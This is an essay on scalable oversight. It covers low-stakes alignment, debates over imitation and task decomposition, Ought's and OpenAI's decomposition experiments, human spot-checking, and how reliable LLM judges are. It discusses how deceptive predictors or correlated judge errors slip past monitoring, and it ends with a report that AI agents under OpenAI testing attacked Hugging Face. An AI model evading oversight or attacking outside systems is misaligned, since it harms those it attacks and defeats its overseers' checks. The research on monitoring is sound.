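In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano sets catastrophes aside and works on the rest of the alignment problem. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over a long period matters. The AI must also be unable to corrupt its own training or seize resources before people can correct it. Developers can then check decisions that actually arise and retrain the model on them, without having to foresee difficult cases. They accept that the model will do badly for a while whenever the work changes.

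He states the goal as a limit on the total loss compared with a model that always acts as people would want. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. The loss should grow no faster than

ρ × k × √T.

If T becomes a hundred times as large, the limit on the total loss becomes ten times as large, and the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. So a system that runs long enough does well on average if ρ and k are small. Mathematicians can prove such a limit only for simple learning problems in which the error surface has a single valley. Christiano argues that neural networks should behave similarly, and says he would revise this view if experiments contradicted it.

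Suppose people keep checking a random share q of the calls as they happen and recognise every error they check. Each bad call then has probability q of being caught, so the first one caught is the jth bad call with probability (1 − q)^(j−1) × q, and the average of j is 1/q. If people check 0.3 per cent of the calls, the system makes 333 bad calls on average, up to and including the first one caught, and one time in twenty it makes about a thousand or more.

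The error rate doesn't appear in this formula. If one call in a hundred is bad, the 333rd bad call comes after about 33,000 calls. If one in 100,000 is bad, it comes after about 33 million. Rarer errors take longer to do damage, but people still find the first one after the same average number of bad calls.

Whether 333 errors are acceptable depends on how much each one costs. At $1,000 each, the loss is about $333,000, which a large company could write off. At $400 million each, even one is too many, and only checking every call guarantees catching the first bad one. Even then, checking helps only if it happens before anyone acts on the output.

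Catching one error must also lead to a correction that prevents others. If the model misreads one supplier's form, people see the mistake after 333 misreadings on average, and retraining can then stop it. Forty unrelated faults of this kind would cause about 13,300 errors on average before each is caught. If the errors are unrelated slips, catching one may not prevent the next, and the losses continue at the same rate. Correction therefore works better when errors share a cause, although voting fails in that case.

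The figure rises if checkers miss errors. If they catch 59 per cent, the average Grossman and Cormack reported for document reviewers, 333 becomes about 565, and if they never recognise a certain error, the figure has no limit. Christiano accepts that this could be dangerous even in a low-stakes world, because things could deteriorate in a thousand small steps, none of which people understand. In a low-stakes setting, checkers don't need to catch every error, but they still have to be able to tell good decisions from bad ones.

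### Do small deviations stay small?

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, questioned the whole approach. He argued that a model that imitated a trustworthy person exactly would have that person's good qualities and no hidden bad ones. But real imitation is inexact, and the next model then imitates a team of inexact copies. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect the guarantee that holds for exact imitation to weaken only slowly as the imitation becomes less exact. An imitation that is close by some numerical measure might still contain exactly the few deviations that a clever system would choose.

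In his numerical example, a vast organisation of copies exchanges a quadrillion messages, and a dishonest predictor gives a millionth of its probability to harmful ones, so about a billion messages would be harmful. To expose the predictor, people compare its forecasts with what real people write, and each comparison lowers its odds against an honest rival by about one part in a million. He estimated that reaching odds of a thousand to one would take seven million comparisons. Each comparison takes a person a day of thought, so the total is about 28,000 years of work. The rule of three gives a figure of the same order, since ruling out a rate of one in a million takes three million clean checks.

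Yudkowsky's other argument holds even if every copy is good. Well-meaning people could each carry out one step of a computation that none of them understands, and their good intentions would not affect what it does. The contract run is a harmless example, since its total was wrong because amendments were counted twice, even though every call was right.

Christiano agreed with much of this in his replies. He doesn't expect perfect imitation, and he accepts that good parts can add up to a bad whole. He argues that a system turns against people only if something in it searches for ways to get results that people don't want. He would start with weak models that don't do this, combine them in ways that don't introduce it, and repeat. At each step, a stronger team would inspect the reasoning of the weaker model it is training, and other methods would be used to look for situations where that model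 might fail. An imperfect copy would then make plenty of mistakes without becoming hostile. On the sampling problem, he guessed that better mathematics could reduce the number of comparisons needed to a fixed number for each bad predictor, but he gave no method.

Yudkowsky's arithmetic is sound for random comparison. Christiano's reply depends on finding bad behaviour by other means, and he said he would largely give up hope for the approach if either the inspection methods or the reliability methods proved impossible. Neither had proved whether small deviations grow. They also disagreed about whether people can split hard thinking into small pieces without handing the real work to a process nobody understands, and Christiano proposed settling that with experiments on simple tasks.

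### What organisations suggest

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, bases his objection on organisations he has worked in and around. In his experience, most employees mean well, and large organisations fail because passing information between employees is hard. People often blame these failures on selfishness and office politics, which copies of one helpful model wouldn't have. A task splits well when each worker can do a part without knowing the rest, and he thinks people are bad at finding such splits in new problems. Even when a manager explains a whole task in detail, the staff can still solve the wrong problem, as often happens in software projects.

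Delegation doesn't solve this, he argues, because someone who can't tell a real expert from an impressive fake usually can't tell who would be a good judge of experts either. Watching the system work doesn't help much, because people who don't know which questions it should ask won't notice when it fails to ask one. Sampling its calls has the same weakness, since an unasked question leaves no call to check.

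Christiano and colleagues had replied to part of this in the 2018 paper. They argued that organisations need to be efficient, whereas a team of copies only has to do somewhat better than one copy to provide a useful training signal. They added that copies can work one after another when a job can't be done in parallel, and that human organisations often outperform individuals. Others have defended an idealised version in which a person can consult unlimited copies. That person could give the whole question to many teams, have them criticise one another's work, and spend more than 99 per cent of the effort on catching mistakes. One defender conceded that the case is harder to make for actual training, where such elaborate structures are impractical.

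Examples of dividing work among many people are mixed. *Task decomposition for scalable oversight* describes an online chess match in 1999 in which Garry Kasparov beat a large crowd of amateurs coordinated by strong players. It also notes that humanity reached the Moon, which no individual could have done. Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, and he is more hopeful about mathematics than about most other subjects. But he doubts a plan that needs nearly every problem to be divisible, because one part that isn't can spoil the whole.

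Efficiency seems to me the weaker part of his argument, since Christiano and colleagues never needed efficiency. His objection about the missing question is harder to answer. Extra copies can criticise every answer they receive, but they can catch a missing question only if one of them thinks of it. Experiments can measure how often that happens if the researchers already know the right answer and the people doing the work see only the pieces.

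## What happened when people supervised only the pieces?

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes the largest experiment of this kind. OpenAI taught a language model to summarise whole books, using an approach based on iterated amplification. Paid labellers trained the model by judging short pieces of its work. Labellers then read 40 new books in full to judge the complete summaries.

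Judging pieces saved a lot of time. A labeller needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as a single piece took. In the time it took to collect about 100,000 comparisons and sample summaries, the labellers could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books.

### A tree of summaries

The model, from the GPT-3 family, could take in only 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, at a time. Software therefore cut each book into about 200 passages, and the model summarised each passage in a leaf call. The first merge calls combined 10 to 13 of these summaries each, and later merge calls combined up to eight, until one summary of the whole book remained. Most of these trees of calls had four levels. Calls also received summaries of earlier parts of the book so the model could follow the story.

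The labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of summaries it had written. A second model learned to predict which summary they would prefer, and the first model trained to write summaries that the second would score highly.

The labellers judged each summary only against the text the model had received. For a merge call, that meant the summaries below it rather than the pages of the book. The lawyers would check merge calls in the contract run by the same standard. Its weakness is that the checker can't see what an earlier call left out. Wu and colleagues would have liked to let labellers consult the book when the summaries were confusing or contradictory. They decided against it because their models could read so little at once, and because it would have complicated the software and the labellers' work.

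At first, the labellers worked only on the opening passages of each book. They then added the merge call that combines those 10 to 13 passages, completing what the team called the first subtree. Finally, the software sampled from the whole tree by choosing a level at random and then a call at that level. It therefore chose the last merge call about as often as all 200 leaf calls together, much as would happen if the lawyers divided their checks evenly among the levels.

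### Forty books read in full

Wu and colleagues tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a website for readers. None of the books were in the model's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. At 12 hours per book for each labeller, the reading alone would have taken about 960 hours.

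Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15 per cent scored 5, a score that human-written summaries sometimes received too. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones. Five of the six non-fiction books were among the seven whose model summaries had the highest average ratings.

Labellers rated summaries of whole books significantly lower than any of the separate subtasks. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up from level to level. Part of the gap may also come from what the labellers could see, since those who rated a merge call had only its inputs, while those who rated the final summary had read the book. In either case, someone who looked only at the subtask ratings would have expected better book summaries.

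Training on the full tree did not beat training on the first subtree, and the last full-tree version of the largest model was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues offer several possible reasons and cannot rule out a bug. They had tuned the largest model very little because of the cost. Only about a third of the tasks in this phase of training were leaf calls, although leaf calls make up roughly nine-tenths of the tree. The labels from higher levels were also noisier, because labellers agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

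That last finding matters for spot checks because people may be least reliable when checking the merge calls near the top, which are most worth checking. If the inputs to a merge call are muddled, two careful checkers can disagree about whether the output is right.

The result for the first subtree is more encouraging. Although labellers had judged only the beginnings of books, the model did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level. Average quality can evidently carry over from a small part of a task to the rest, but a test with 40 books is too small to show whether the same is true of rare errors.

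### A dance mistaken for a proposal

In one mistake, the model summarized a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks the main character for "their hand" as a request for "her hand in marriage". The request was an invitation to dance, which is clear only from the rest of the chapter.

A labeller who saw only the passage might well accept that summary. The merge calls above could then pass on the false proposal, each accurate to its own input. More checks of the same kind would also miss the mistake. A checker who saw the whole chapter would probably catch it, but only if the sample included that call. A random sample of 10 of the 200 leaf calls would include it 5 per cent of the time.

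Some failures occur even though no individual call is wrong. Wu and colleagues give the example of small details, scattered through a book, that suggest growing love or resentment. Each detail is too minor to belong in its chapter's summary, so the leaf calls are right to omit it, and the merge calls never receive it. A checker could approve every call even though the final summary lacked one of the book's main themes. The double-counted amendments in the contract run were the same kind of failure.

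Other errors are easier to catch. The model's summary of a prequel to the *Hunger Games* novels included characters from the original trilogy who do not appear in the prequel. A checker who compares that summary with its input can see that the input never names them. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency, which almost any reader would notice from the final text alone.

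| Failure | Can a check of single calls find it? | What the checker needs in view |
|---|---|---|
| A character from another book | Yes | The call's own input |
| A dance summarised as a proposal | Yes, at one leaf call | The surrounding chapter |
| A clue that matters only later, as in a mystery | Only with hindsight | The rest of the book |
| A theme too faint for any chapter summary | No | The whole book and the final summary |

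Telling every call what to look for can preserve some of the details. Wu and colleagues tried this by adding a question about a book or film script to every prompt in the tree. By their own count, the final text gave a correct answer to 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 when the calls only summarised. This method means rerunning the whole tree for each question, and it works only if someone thinks to ask about the theme.

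Current models can read a whole novel in one call, so they don't have to repeat these particular mistakes. But the hundred thousand contracts still have to be split among many calls, and a contract can depend on a definition in another file, just as the passage depended on its chapter.

### Forty-one programmers and one bug

Ought ran its early experiments with people in place of models. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a game from autumn 2018 in which 103 volunteers worked on mathematical programming puzzles. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and the code so far, then handed over to someone who had not seen the earlier work. The players started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

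The longest chain had 41 players. They made real progress on their puzzle, but one wrong line of code reached the last player uncorrected. The players could see the line, but the program had become too complicated to understand and debug in ten minutes. The time limit therefore had much the same effect as a limit on what they could see.

One participant recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear, self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On other puzzles, ten minutes was barely enough to read the notes.

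The game could not show whether hard problems can be split. Ought (2018) noted that some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either, so it was hard to tell whether splitting caused a failure. Most players also took part too rarely to improve. Goldhaber and Evans call the work exploratory, and the team decided not to continue it.

Ought also tried a tree like the one in its original thought experiment. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people worked mainly on reading questions from the SAT, the American university entrance test, usually with 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. The organisers thought more time would have fixed this, and began letting people who knew the whole text answer the less interesting subquestions directly.

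### Judges who could read 650 characters

In March 2019, Ought switched from having people produce answers in pieces to having them evaluate answers in pieces. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives two main reasons. Producing an answer to any interesting question required an enormous tree, and judging a finished answer is often easier than finding one.

In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to trick the judge with a plausible wrong one. Neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each pair of replies went to a new judge, who had to pick the honest one in the same way.

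Ought reported that it had not yet shown this to work reliably. Participants struggled to invent good strategies, and those they found often depended on the game's particular rules. Ordinary mistakes could let the dishonest expert win, so the team planned to give each piece to several people and take a vote. The trees also grew too large again. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and never produced an answer. To get trees to finish, the team had the two experts agree on a single branch to explore and accept each other's answers everywhere else.

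The next version was smaller and produced numerical results. In Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. The expert supported the claim with a small tree of subclaims and quotations, and a second expert chose quotations to rebut each step. At least four judges rated each step without seeing the other steps, and the claim passed only if every step passed.

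The main analysis covered 49 reviews, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Judges who saw a claim without any evidence did no better than chance. With the two-level trees, the result depended heavily on how the team combined the judges' ratings. One rule passed 10 of the true claims and only 1 of the false ones, but the team chose that rule after seeing the data. Another reasonable rule passed 12 of the true claims and 9 of the false ones.

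The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and on average leaned towards believing claims, including false ones. In eight of those nine false passes, the judges overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and nothing in the tree connected the excitement to the politics. The second expert could not show that this link was missing, because they could reply only with quotations.

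Another false claim described the activists in a film as high-school students. The supporting quotations, which called them "kids" and "brats", made the claim sound convincing, but elsewhere the review says that one of them has finished college. The human judges faced the same difficulty as the model did with the request for a dance. The context needed to correct the claim was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could hold only 200.

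Ought hoped that judges with no knowledge of a subject could eventually spot-check experts' arguments about it. These results fall far short of that. Ought's own staff supplied the claims and picked ones that suited small trees, and the experiment could not show that two levels worked better than one. The team thought larger trees, clearer instructions and rebuttals in the expert's own words would help, but had not tested any of them.

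### Finding the step that failed

By 2023, Ought was splitting work among language models again, this time to answer questions about scientific papers. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) start with a simple chain of calls and run it on papers for which people have already supplied the right answers. When an answer is wrong, a developer opens a record of every call, finds the step that failed, rewrites it or splits it further, and repeats the process.

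The method worked well on papers that the developers had set aside for testing. Accuracy rose from 25 to 65 per cent at describing the placebo in a medical trial, although that test had only 20 papers. It rose from 53 to 70 per cent at judging whether patients had kept to their treatment, over 135 cases, and from 38 to 69 per cent at answering questions about language-processing papers.

In the treatment task, the original system used one call to select the most relevant paragraph and another to answer from it. The records also showed that the first call caused four-fifths of the system's errors. In these 51 cases, the system reported that the paper did not mention the matter when it did, because the selected paragraph did not mention it. The second call's answer was correct given the paragraph it received, so a person who compared its answers with those paragraphs would have marked all 51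 as right.

To catch these errors, a checker has to examine the selecting call with the whole paper in view. Most of the possible gain also lay in better selection. When Reppert and colleagues supplied the right paragraphs, the score of the unchanged answering step rose from 53 to 77 per cent.

Inspection can also correct developers' ideas about what helps. To decide whether a trial had used a placebo, they built a detailed procedure that identified each group of patients and asked what it had received. They also had the model check each paragraph separately for evidence of a placebo. Accuracy rose from 71 to 98 per cent, but the records showed that nearly all the gain came from the paragraph-by-paragraph checks. A simple search for words such as "placebo" reached 94 per cent.

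The developers always had the correct answer, so they knew which records to open. The lawyers don't have the correct answers, and almost every record they drew at random would be of a call that went well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can trace a known mistake to its source, but it didn't test whether they would have noticed the mistake themselves.

### Do people notice an error when it is in front of them?

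Recent studies have tested this with AI agents that carry out a task in many steps and show a record of what they did. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, with 12 participants in each.

Participants in the first study could watch the agent, correct it and read its record. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts gave a wrong answer. In six runs the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them found the right answer. In another task, a participant read in the record that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket and believed it, although the basket held only two.

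In the second study, participants judged finished answers using one of three kinds of summary. They recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent when it was a text with links to evidence, and 65 per cent when it was a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking is uncertain because each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

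These rates are similar to those of the document reviewers described earlier. If the lawyers did no better, 300 clean checks would support an upper bound of only 1.5 to 2.5 per cent on the error rate.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than users of the old display. The study had twelve participants, too few to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy. Still, a team that measured only speed and confidence would have considered the new display a clear success.

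*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people who worked with a coding agent on tasks with a silent defect, such as faulty refund logic. In 35 of the 71 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, for instance by running the code. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the problem in 26, or 37 per cent of all cases.

In most of the failures, participants had not uncovered any sign of the defect. About nine in ten did some extra checking in the first round of tasks, but in half of all cases their checks never touched the defect. They checked about as often in the second round but did better, mainly because they targeted their checks better and understood the results better. Even when the call to examine is picked at random, a person still has to decide what to test in it.

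*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) has the design closest to the contract run. A language model splits the checking of a factual claim into steps, and participants work through ten claims. Three claims have one or two wrong steps and a wrong final verdict. Two more have the right verdict but include a step that the supplied documents can't confirm. Because participants see all ten claims, the study tests how people respond to faulty steps, not whether a small sample would have included them.

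A search for trials from 2025 and 2026 found none that planted errors in a large run, let people check a random sample of its calls, and measured how often they accepted a wrong merged answer. Such a trial would need to measure how often people recognise a planted error in the calls they check, separately for leaf and merge calls, and with different amounts of the source material in view. How often the sample includes a planted error can be calculated without a trial.

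## Can models do the checking that people have no time for?

The lawyers have time to check 300 of the 100,000 leaf calls, but a second model could check them all. It would receive each contract and the first model's answer, and mark the answer right or wrong. Researchers call a model used this way a judge. The model it checks is the worker.

A model judge's verdicts are only useful if someone knows how often they are wrong. If no person checks anything, a guarantee can cover only agreement with the judge. This was the case in BARGAIN's tests, where GPT-4o supplied the reference judgements. The lawyers can do better by using their 300 checks to measure the judge's mistakes and then correcting for them.

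### Correcting the judge with a human sample

Suppose the lawyers count every slip in a leaf call, however small, as an error, and the judge flags 10,800 of the 100,000 calls. That 10.8 per cent includes false alarms and leaves out any errors the judge missed. The lawyers draw 300 calls at random and mark them without seeing the judge's verdicts. They find 30 errors, of which the judge had flagged 27. The judge had also flagged 6 of the calls that the lawyers marked as correct.

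In this sample the judge flagged 33 calls and the lawyers 30, so the judge overstated the error rate by 3 in 300, or one percentage point. Subtracting that point from 10.8 gives an estimate of 9.8 per cent. As a formula, the estimated error rate is

(1/N) × ΣJ + (1/n) × Σ(H − J).

J is 1 if the judge flags a call and 0 if it doesn't, and H codes the lawyers' verdict the same way. The first sum runs over all N calls and the second over the n calls in the sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 and called it prediction-powered inference.

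The judge can be badly biased without biasing the estimate, because the random sample measures the bias. If the judge flagged every call, the first term would be 100 per cent, the second would be minus 90 per cent, and the estimate would be the lawyers' 10 per cent.

A good judge makes the estimate more precise. The first term has no sampling error because the judge has marked every call, and H − J is zero for the 291 sampled calls on which the judge and the lawyers agree. The 95 per cent interval is therefore about 2 points either side of the estimate, compared with 3.4 points for the lawyers' verdicts alone. Without the judge, the lawyers would need to check about 900 calls to get an interval this narrow.

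The gain is much smaller when errors are rare. The table assumes a judge that flags 90 per cent of wrong calls and 2 per cent of right ones.

| | 10% of calls wrong | 1% of calls wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls the judge flags | 10.8% | 2.9% |
| Standard error, 300 human checks alone | 1.7 points | 0.57 points |
| Standard error, corrected judge | 1.0 points | 0.83 points |
| Standard error, corrected judge with the best weight | 0.9 points | 0.49 points |
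| Human checks alone that would match the last row | about 1,090 | about 410 |

When 1 per cent of the calls are wrong, the judge correctly flags 900 and raises about 1,980 false alarms. The correction then has to remove so much noise that the lawyers would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. Refined versions of the method multiply J by a weight in both terms, so that a poor judge counts for less. The best weight here is about 0.3, but the lawyers would have to estimate it from a sample with only about three errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) cites studies showing that estimating the weight from few human verdicts can add a lot of uncertainty.

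### Errors that the judge passes

Suppose the lawyers look only for serious errors, and neither they nor the judge finds any in the 300 sampled calls. The correction is zero, but by the rule of three the judge could still be missing serious errors in up to 1 per cent of all calls. The lawyers' 300 checks would have supported the same limit without a judge.

More verdicts from the judge cannot lower that limit. If the judge and the worker both misread the form that puts the clause under "Assignment", the judge will approve all thousand wrong answers, and only a person who reads one of those contracts will find the problem.

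A judge can still help to find individual errors. If it flags the $400 million supply contract, a lawyer reviewing the flagged calls will see it, whereas 300 random checks would almost certainly miss it. But it is hard to know how likely the judge is to flag such a contract. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the sample of 300 contains about three errors. Even if the judge caught all three, we could conclude only that its detection rate is probably at least 37 per cent, because a judge with that rate would catch all three about 5 per cent of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Supporting a rate of at least 90 per cent would take about 2,900 checks, as it did for recall.

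### When does a judge save human work?

Choi and colleagues compared two uses of human verdicts. People can mark the worker's answers directly, or they can measure how often a judge is wrong and let it mark the answers. The correction in this comparison differs from the prediction-powered one. Let d be the share of wrong calls that the judge flags, g the share of right calls it flags by mistake, and p the true error rate. The judge then flags a share F = dp + g(1 − p) of all calls, which gives

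p = (F − g) / (d − g).

For the judge in the table, with 10 per cent of calls wrong, this is (0.108 − 0.02)/(0.9 − 0.02), or 10 per cent. The formula divides any sampling error in the numerator by d − g, so a judge that flags wrong calls only slightly more often than right ones produces a very uncertain estimate, however many calls it marks.

From this, Choi and colleagues derive the number of human verdicts that direct checking needs, divided by the number that the judge needs for the same precision:

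p(1 − p)(d − g)² / [(1 − p)√(g(1 − g)) + p√(d(1 − d))]².

The judge saves human work if the ratio is above 1. For the judge in the table, the ratio is 2.9 when 10 per cent of calls are wrong and 0.38 when 1 per cent are. At 1 per cent, using the judge would take more than two and a half times as many human verdicts as direct checking.

They tested this with eight models on 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Each model judged the answers of the other seven, and only 6 of the 56 pairs had a ratio above 1. No pair did on 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, which include images. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Its ratio of 1.45 means a saving of about 31 per cent.

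Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84 per cent of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, but the ratio was 0.25, so using it would take four times as many human verdicts as direct checking. GPT-5.5 had answered 80.5 per cent of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right about 80 per cent of the time without finding any errors.

For the six successful pairs, Choi and colleagues also calculated how much a human verdict must cost for the judge to save as much as it costs to run. The break-even costs ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 per verdict. Ten minutes of a lawyer's time probably costs more than $21.55, so in the contract run the judge's running cost would matter less than how well it tells right answers from wrong ones.

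The comparison favours the judge by assuming that people already have enough right and wrong answers to measure it on. When one call in a hundred is wrong, people would have to check about 10,000 calls to collect 100 wrong answers. But the comparison also puts the judge at a disadvantage, because it uses human verdicts only to measure the judge. The prediction-powered estimate also uses those verdicts as direct evidence about the error rate, so it might save work for more than six of the pairs.

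The worker's own stated confidence is a cheaper aid. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by stated confidence and sampled each group in proportion to its size. With 200 human verdicts, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 for a plain random sample of the same size. Taking equal numbers from each group raised the error to 4.56 points, because the largest groups then got too few checks. Grouping helps whenever more confident answers are right more often, even if the model is overconfident, as all eight models were on the image questions, one of them by 59.6 points.

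### Audits that can stop at any time

With a plain random sample, the lawyers have to fix the number of checks in advance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that, like BARGAIN, avoids that restriction. The audit also uses models to decide which items people should check.

The items arrive one at a time, and several cheap models judge each of them. From their outputs and the human verdicts so far, the software predicts what a person would decide and how uncertain that prediction is. It then sets a probability π that a person checks the item. The probability is higher when the human verdict is harder to predict, and it never falls below a fixed minimum. A random draw decides whether the check takes place. In its basic form, the item's score is

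M + (R/π) × (H − M),

where M is the predicted verdict, H is the human one, and R is 1 if a person checked the item and 0 otherwise. Dividing by π corrects for the uneven chances of a check, as SUPG's weights do. When π is the same for every item, the average score is essentially the prediction-powered estimate.

To let checking stop at any time, the software runs an imaginary bet against each possible value of the true rate. Each bet starts with $1, which grows or shrinks with every new score. If the value is correct, the bet is fair, so its money has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching $20. The software rules out any value whose bet reaches $20, and the remaining values form a 95 per cent interval. The lawyers could look at this interval after every check and stop when it was narrow enough.

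Gao and colleagues tried the method on Chatbot Arena, a collection of cases in which people chose the better of two model replies. They used it to estimate how often the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same choice. For an interval 10 points wide, the method needed about 870 human verdicts, while the best rival needed about 1,100. It needed 483 instead of 566 to estimate the average political leaning of news articles, and 616 instead of 742 to estimate the share of headlines containing misinformation. Gao and colleagues report a saving of roughly 10 to 25 per cent across interval widths and datasets.

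The competing methods also used model predictions, so these figures do not show a saving over people working alone. A random sample of fixed size needs at most 385 human verdicts for an interval 10 points wide, by the standard formula and without a model judge. That is fewer than the new method needed on any of the three datasets. The new method needs more because it lets the checker stop at any time.

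The benefit of using models as judges is clearer when the number of human checks is fixed. In a simulation with about 500 human verdicts, the method's interval was 7.0 points wide, whereas 500 verdicts without a judge would give about 8.8. Adding the judges made the 500 checks about as precise as 785 checks without them. A team that knows how many checks it has time for should therefore probably fix that number and use the judges only to improve precision.

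The method's intervals are valid even if the judges are inaccurate, as long as people check items at random with known probabilities. In one simulation, all the judges failed in the same way on about 8 per cent of the items, and the intervals still contained the true value at least 95 per cent of the time. The guarantee also assumes that the items come from an unchanging population and that the human verdicts contain no errors.

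Having people check the items on which the judges disagreed did markedly worse than sampling evenly. Having them check the items on which the judges were undecided did about as well as even sampling. The rule that learned from earlier human verdicts needed about 10 per cent fewer checks.

The points above concern the precision of an average. The same rule can make it harder to find a rare error that the models share. When the models' outputs suggest that the human verdict is certain, π, the chance of a human check, drops to its minimum. Suppose people check 0.3 per cent of the contracts on average and the minimum is 0.1 per cent. A contract that every model confidently misreads then has a 0.1 per cent chance of being checked, a third of its chance in a plain random sample of the same size.

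### How often do judge and worker make the same mistake?

Suppose the worker gets 1,000 of 100,000 calls wrong, and the judge checks every call. If the judge misses 5 per cent of the wrong calls, regardless of why the worker got them wrong, 50 errors go undetected. If it makes the same mistake as the worker on 60 per cent of the wrong calls, 600 go undetected. The judge's overall accuracy is only about half a percentage point lower in the second case, because the extra 550 errors are spread over 100,000 verdicts.

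*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows that models often make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the rate was 42.3 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent by chance.

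Almost every pair of models agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Some pairs agreed much more often than one would expect from knowing who made them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

More accurate models tended to share more errors, especially in the collection of 71 models. In that collection, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60 per cent of the questions that both missed. For two models one standard deviation more accurate than average, the fitted figure was about 74 per cent. A shared developer added only 2 points. In the larger collection, the same increase in accuracy added about 5 points, while a shared developer added 7 and a shared underlying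 design about 8. A judge from another company is therefore a sensible choice, but it may still make the same mistakes.

The same study reports that Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They used a different measure, which corrects for accuracy, counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and uses the probabilities each model assigns to the options. Their paper also examines how judges favour models that resemble them.

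Shared mistakes distort a judge's scores in a predictable way. *Correlated Errors* had judges mark an answer as right if it matched their own. Suppose a judge is right on 90 per cent of questions, a worker is right on 80 per cent, and both are wrong on 7 per cent. If they choose the same wrong option in 60 per cent of the cases where both are wrong, the judge accepts wrong answers on 4.2 per cent of all questions. It also rejects right answers on the 3 per cent where only the judge is wrong. The worker therefore scores 81.2 per cent instead of 80, and the judge accepts about a fifth of the worker's errors.

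In the study, judges generally overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. The underrating matters when a judge oversees AI more capable than itself. A judge that can't solve a problem will reject right answers to it, so besides missing errors, it will raise many false alarms that people have to sort through.

The lawyers most need to know how often the judge is wrong when the worker is, because on a yes-or-no question the two then agree and the error passes. These results do not give that number, but the later test by Choi and colleagues measured it directly. On the image questions, GPT-5.5 accepted 84 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. At those rates, a judge of the contract run would pass 400 of the 1,000 errors and flag more than 15,000 correct calls. Reading contracts may well be easier than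 answering those questions, but the lawyers would have to check that before relying on it.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outsiders tried to work out what the agents had done. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

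The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts of what single agents had thought and done, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, and a person would need about 50 hours to read one million.

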